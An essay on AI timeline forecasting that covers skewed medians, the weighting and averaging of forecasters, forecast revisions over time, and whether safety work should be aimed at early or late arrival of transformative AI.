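Some readers think the authors should have set the story in 2029 or 2030, because people will dismiss the whole group if 2027 passes quietly. One author replied that the most likely year is a fair choice as long as it isn't too far into either tail and the authors are open about it. Another reader compared the story to a project plan. If every step goes as expected, the work takes four months, but a sensible estimate is six, because something will probably cause a delay. A step-by-step plan can only describe the four-month version, since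 nobody can predict what the delay will be.

In March 2026 Ord expected critics to treat the forecast as discredited once 2027 came. By November the forecasters again thought that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and the press again reported a single year. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in its headline that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", which is only the early end of the range.

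For ordinary conversation, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do for admitted students' test scores, but the person who had asked for advice thought three numbers would only confuse most of his friends. Ord's wording is easier to follow, but people attach different numbers to "probably", so a forecaster writing for officials should give the percentages too.

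### Why medians do not add up

Forecasters often publish a median date for each of several milestones, and readers subtract one from another to estimate the time between them. When the forecasts are skewed, this estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, independently of the other. The median length of each stage is one year. But both stages are quick only 36% of the time, so the median time to finish both is 11 years. Subtracting the first stage's median from this total would suggest that the second stage takes ten years.

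Greenblatt gives a real example in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. One of his milestones is when a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. A later one is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. His medians for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but if the company reaches the first before 2035, his median for the remaining wait is about 1.75 years. This is partly because he expects faster progress if the first milestone comes early.

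Forecasting models have the same problem. In the two-stage example, setting both stages to their median length gives a total of two years, although the median total is 11. The AI Futures Project therefore lists the date its model gives with median inputs separately from the median date. In January, newspapers had used the date with median inputs.

### Combining forecasts

Ord thinks averaging the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable approach. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2032, and another gives 10%. With equal weights, the average is 35%. If 2032 ends without an arrival, the second forecaster should get more weight than the first, having thought this outcome more likely.

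| | Forecaster who gave 60% | Forecaster who gave 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance given to no arrival | 40% | 90% |
| Weight times chance | 20% | 45% |
| Weight afterwards | 31% | 69% |

The forecaster who expected AI early now has less weight in the average but is still included. If that forecaster now gives a 50% chance that AI will arrive in the next five years and the other gives 10%, the new weighted average is 22%, compared with 30% if the weights had stayed equal.

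Taking the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds gives a probability of 29%, compared with 35% from averaging their probabilities, because it gives more influence to whoever is closer to certainty. This difference is small compared with the gap between their two forecasts.

The August forecasts for AI that replaces software engineers can be combined in the same way. Lifland gave a 50% chance that such AI would arrive by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo just under 90%, for an average of about two thirds.

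An average can count the same opinion twice. Suppose the 10% forecaster hears about the 60% forecast, averages the two and publishes 35%. A reader who then averages 60% and 35% gets 47.5%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. To avoid this, Greenblatt usually publishes probabilities close to what he would think without deferring to others. Readers can then average the forecasts themselves.

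### Do forecasters' revisions cancel out?

A forecaster who expects to hold a higher probability next year should raise it now. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2032, and a 40% chance that the next year's progress will be fast, which would raise their forecast to 51%. Then slow progress, which has a 60% chance, must lower it to 16%, because 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 16% = 30%. They know they will revise the forecast, but the average change they expect is zero.

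Revisions to an expected date are harder to interpret than revisions to a probability. If AI has a constant one-in-15 chance of arriving each year, a sound forecaster always expects it in 15 years, and so moves the expected date back by a year each year it fails to arrive. The 14-in-15 chance of that one-year delay exactly offsets the one-in-15 chance that AI arrives next year, 14 years earlier than expected. A long run of small delays is therefore weak evidence of bias, weaker than a long run of moves towards earlier dates would be.

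Greenblatt's forecasts are a good test because he kept the same event and deadline. At the start of 2025, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development before 2029. Greenblatt (2025) lowered this to 15% later that year because GPT-5 was slightly below trend and he had not seen fast progress in 2025. In early 2026, several models did better than he expected, and he raised it to about 26%, almost exactly where he had started.

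Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts cover a longer period.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

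Kokotajlo's revisions since the start of 2025 have also roughly cancelled out. In November the group called him its most bullish member, so he was presumably near the top of its 35–65% range for arrival before 2028, which would put his median back in 2027.

Lifland's record looks less balanced. Between 2021 and April 2025 he revised his median five times, each time to an earlier date. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. He explains that in 2021 he discounted early forecasts because he thought people who worked on AI were biased towards them. Over a five-year period, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, also moved earlier, from about 50 years away to about five. Either these forecasters started with dates that were too late, or AI advanced faster than they expected several times in a row.

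In 2025, almost everyone who publishes repeated forecasts moved to a later date, and in 2026 they moved to an earlier one. They were reacting to the same models and reports, so any mistakes they made were not independent, and two years are too few to show whether their revisions are biased.

The November revisions do suggest that the group's forecasts had been too confident. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The group now estimates from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by that much. If a model is well calibrated, a surprise that large should occur only about once in 25 forecasts. The group had also felt somewhat more confident in August because three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' productivity and revenue, gave similar dates. But the same people had guessed the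 inputs for all three, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the error was slight. Someone who trusts this pattern should already have moved to earlier dates, and has no reason to move again each time another forecaster does the same.

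Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have now revised their forecasts too far. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which is only weak evidence of whether an excellent AI researcher would soon surpass experts in every other field. Suppose a forecaster raises the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 from 30% to 70%. If they think there is a 50% chance that AI better than experts at everything would follow that year, the probability of this broader AI rises from 15% to 35%. If they think the chance is 10%, it rises only from 3% to 7%. Two forecasters can therefore fully accept METR's report and still give very different probabilities.

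More data should reduce uncertainty on average, but not every time. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of evidence would narrow its forecast, one of the forecasters answered that it probably would if AI seemed to be on schedule or early. If AI seemed to be late, the remaining probability would spread over many more years, and the forecast could widen.

### Announcing updates in advance

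Forecasters have good reason to say beforehand what would change their minds, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. A forecaster who does this also has to consider the opposite result. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal and said that a win would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. To be consistent, he had to lower that probability to about 28% if AI failed.

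*AI 2027* has been useful in this way because it contains many predictions that could later be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, the story's takeoff, which fills 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, the figure was about 75%. The story was too fast, while most of the forecasts Todd scored were too slow, and readers can check both findings because the forecasters wrote down their numbers.

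An announcement can also keep people from overreacting to a failed prediction. Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that this prediction would be clearly false by the middle of that year. It also forecast that AI would still be very impressive by early 2027, perhaps doubling the speed of research engineering at leading companies and usually completing tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. If only the more modest forecast comes true, readers will know that someone expected this and that Anthropic's miss is no reason to think AI has stalled.

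### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord fears that many government ministers will hear that experts are unsure and choose the date that suits them. He imagines a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts think it will probably stay quiet, but the mayor would be irresponsible to plan only for that outcome.

Waiting until the experts agree would not work either. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the transition is almost here, when there will be time only for crude, last-minute measures. The events of 2026 mostly support him. Forecasters got strong evidence before the transition, but by then many of them thought it was only a year or two away, which is too little time to negotiate a treaty or train a new generation of researchers.

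He recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival more effort than its probability alone would justify, since people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and charities hedge too little, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may hedge too much, in effect betting on an early date. One critic replied that they hedge badly, because too many of them research problems that would take years to solve and too few try to slow AI down, which would help most if little time is left.

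If AI comes later, it will arrive in a different world. By 2035 the United States will have a president nobody can now predict. Other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Ord concludes that people should be less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge today, and should avoid statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years. He told Wiblin that investing in a European AI project would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away.

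A late arrival also leaves time for slow projects, such as starting a research field or training students. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. In March he gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book still has 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Ord once decided there was no time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

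The 80% depends on Ord's forecast. In the same month, Greenblatt gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years. If that is the deadline, the book keeps only half its value, so it would have to be worth at least twice as much as a project with immediate benefits, instead of 1.25 times as much. Many slow projects would still meet this threshold, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI.

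### Does early arrival deserve extra weight?

In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt accepted that forecasts should be broad but said that most people should still focus on early arrival, because he thinks work aimed at it achieves more. He argues that fewer people are doing such work now than will be later, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He also thinks an early transition would be more dangerous, leaving more risk to reduce, and that people reason better about situations that are close and concrete.

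Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and work counts three times as much if it arrives early as if it arrives late. Early arrival then has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and late arrival has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so early arrival has 43% of the total. The next table shows how this share depends on the probability of early arrival and on how much more work counts in that case.

| Chance of early arrival | Work counts equally | Work counts 3 times as much if early | Work counts 5 times as much if early |
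|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 56% |
| 35% | 35% | 62% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 83% |

If work has three times the leverage when AI arrives early, Ord's 20% chance of early arrival still leaves most of the weight on late arrival, while Greenblatt's 50% puts three quarters on early arrival. They could therefore agree about leverage and still give opposite advice. The weights also don't determine how to divide people's effort, because as more people prepare for an early arrival, each additional person achieves less. Someone with ten years of experience in government may do more good there than by switching to urgent technical work.

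Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the multiplier itself, noting that waiting lets people build up money, staff and understanding. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow two- to sixfold, though a movement can also shrink or drift from its goals.

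The note also estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. If work reduces the risk of losing control three times as much when AI comes early, the lower value of success reduces that multiplier to between 2 and 2.3. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the early scenario's share of the weight then falls from 43% to 33–37%. The estimates are rough, and the researchers describe the note as preliminary.

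They conclude that the best period to aim for depends on the work. For preventing an AI takeover, they favor aiming at an arrival two to ten years away. People who can do research or policy work immediately should aim early in that period, and funders later in it, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, they favor aiming at an arrival more than ten years away. Greenblatt finds this last argument the most persuasive against his view, but he doubts that such a large share of the work should go to improving the future, or that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late.

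In July Ord agreed that work on early arrival is more neglected and more concrete, but he still rejects advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He wants people to specialise, with some preparing for next year and others for the 2040s, so that the community covers the range. Greenblatt's "most people" is also compatible with this split, so they differ mainly over how large each group should be.

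They also disagree about what happens if people prepare for the wrong date. Greenblatt expects preparations for an early transition to remain useful if AI comes late, but thinks slow projects help less if it comes early. A commenter doubted that preparing for an early date is so harmless, because AI companies use the prospect of early AI to justify building more powerful systems themselves. Ord worries that if people spend years warning that AI is about to transform the world, they may lose credibility and find nobody listening in 2035.
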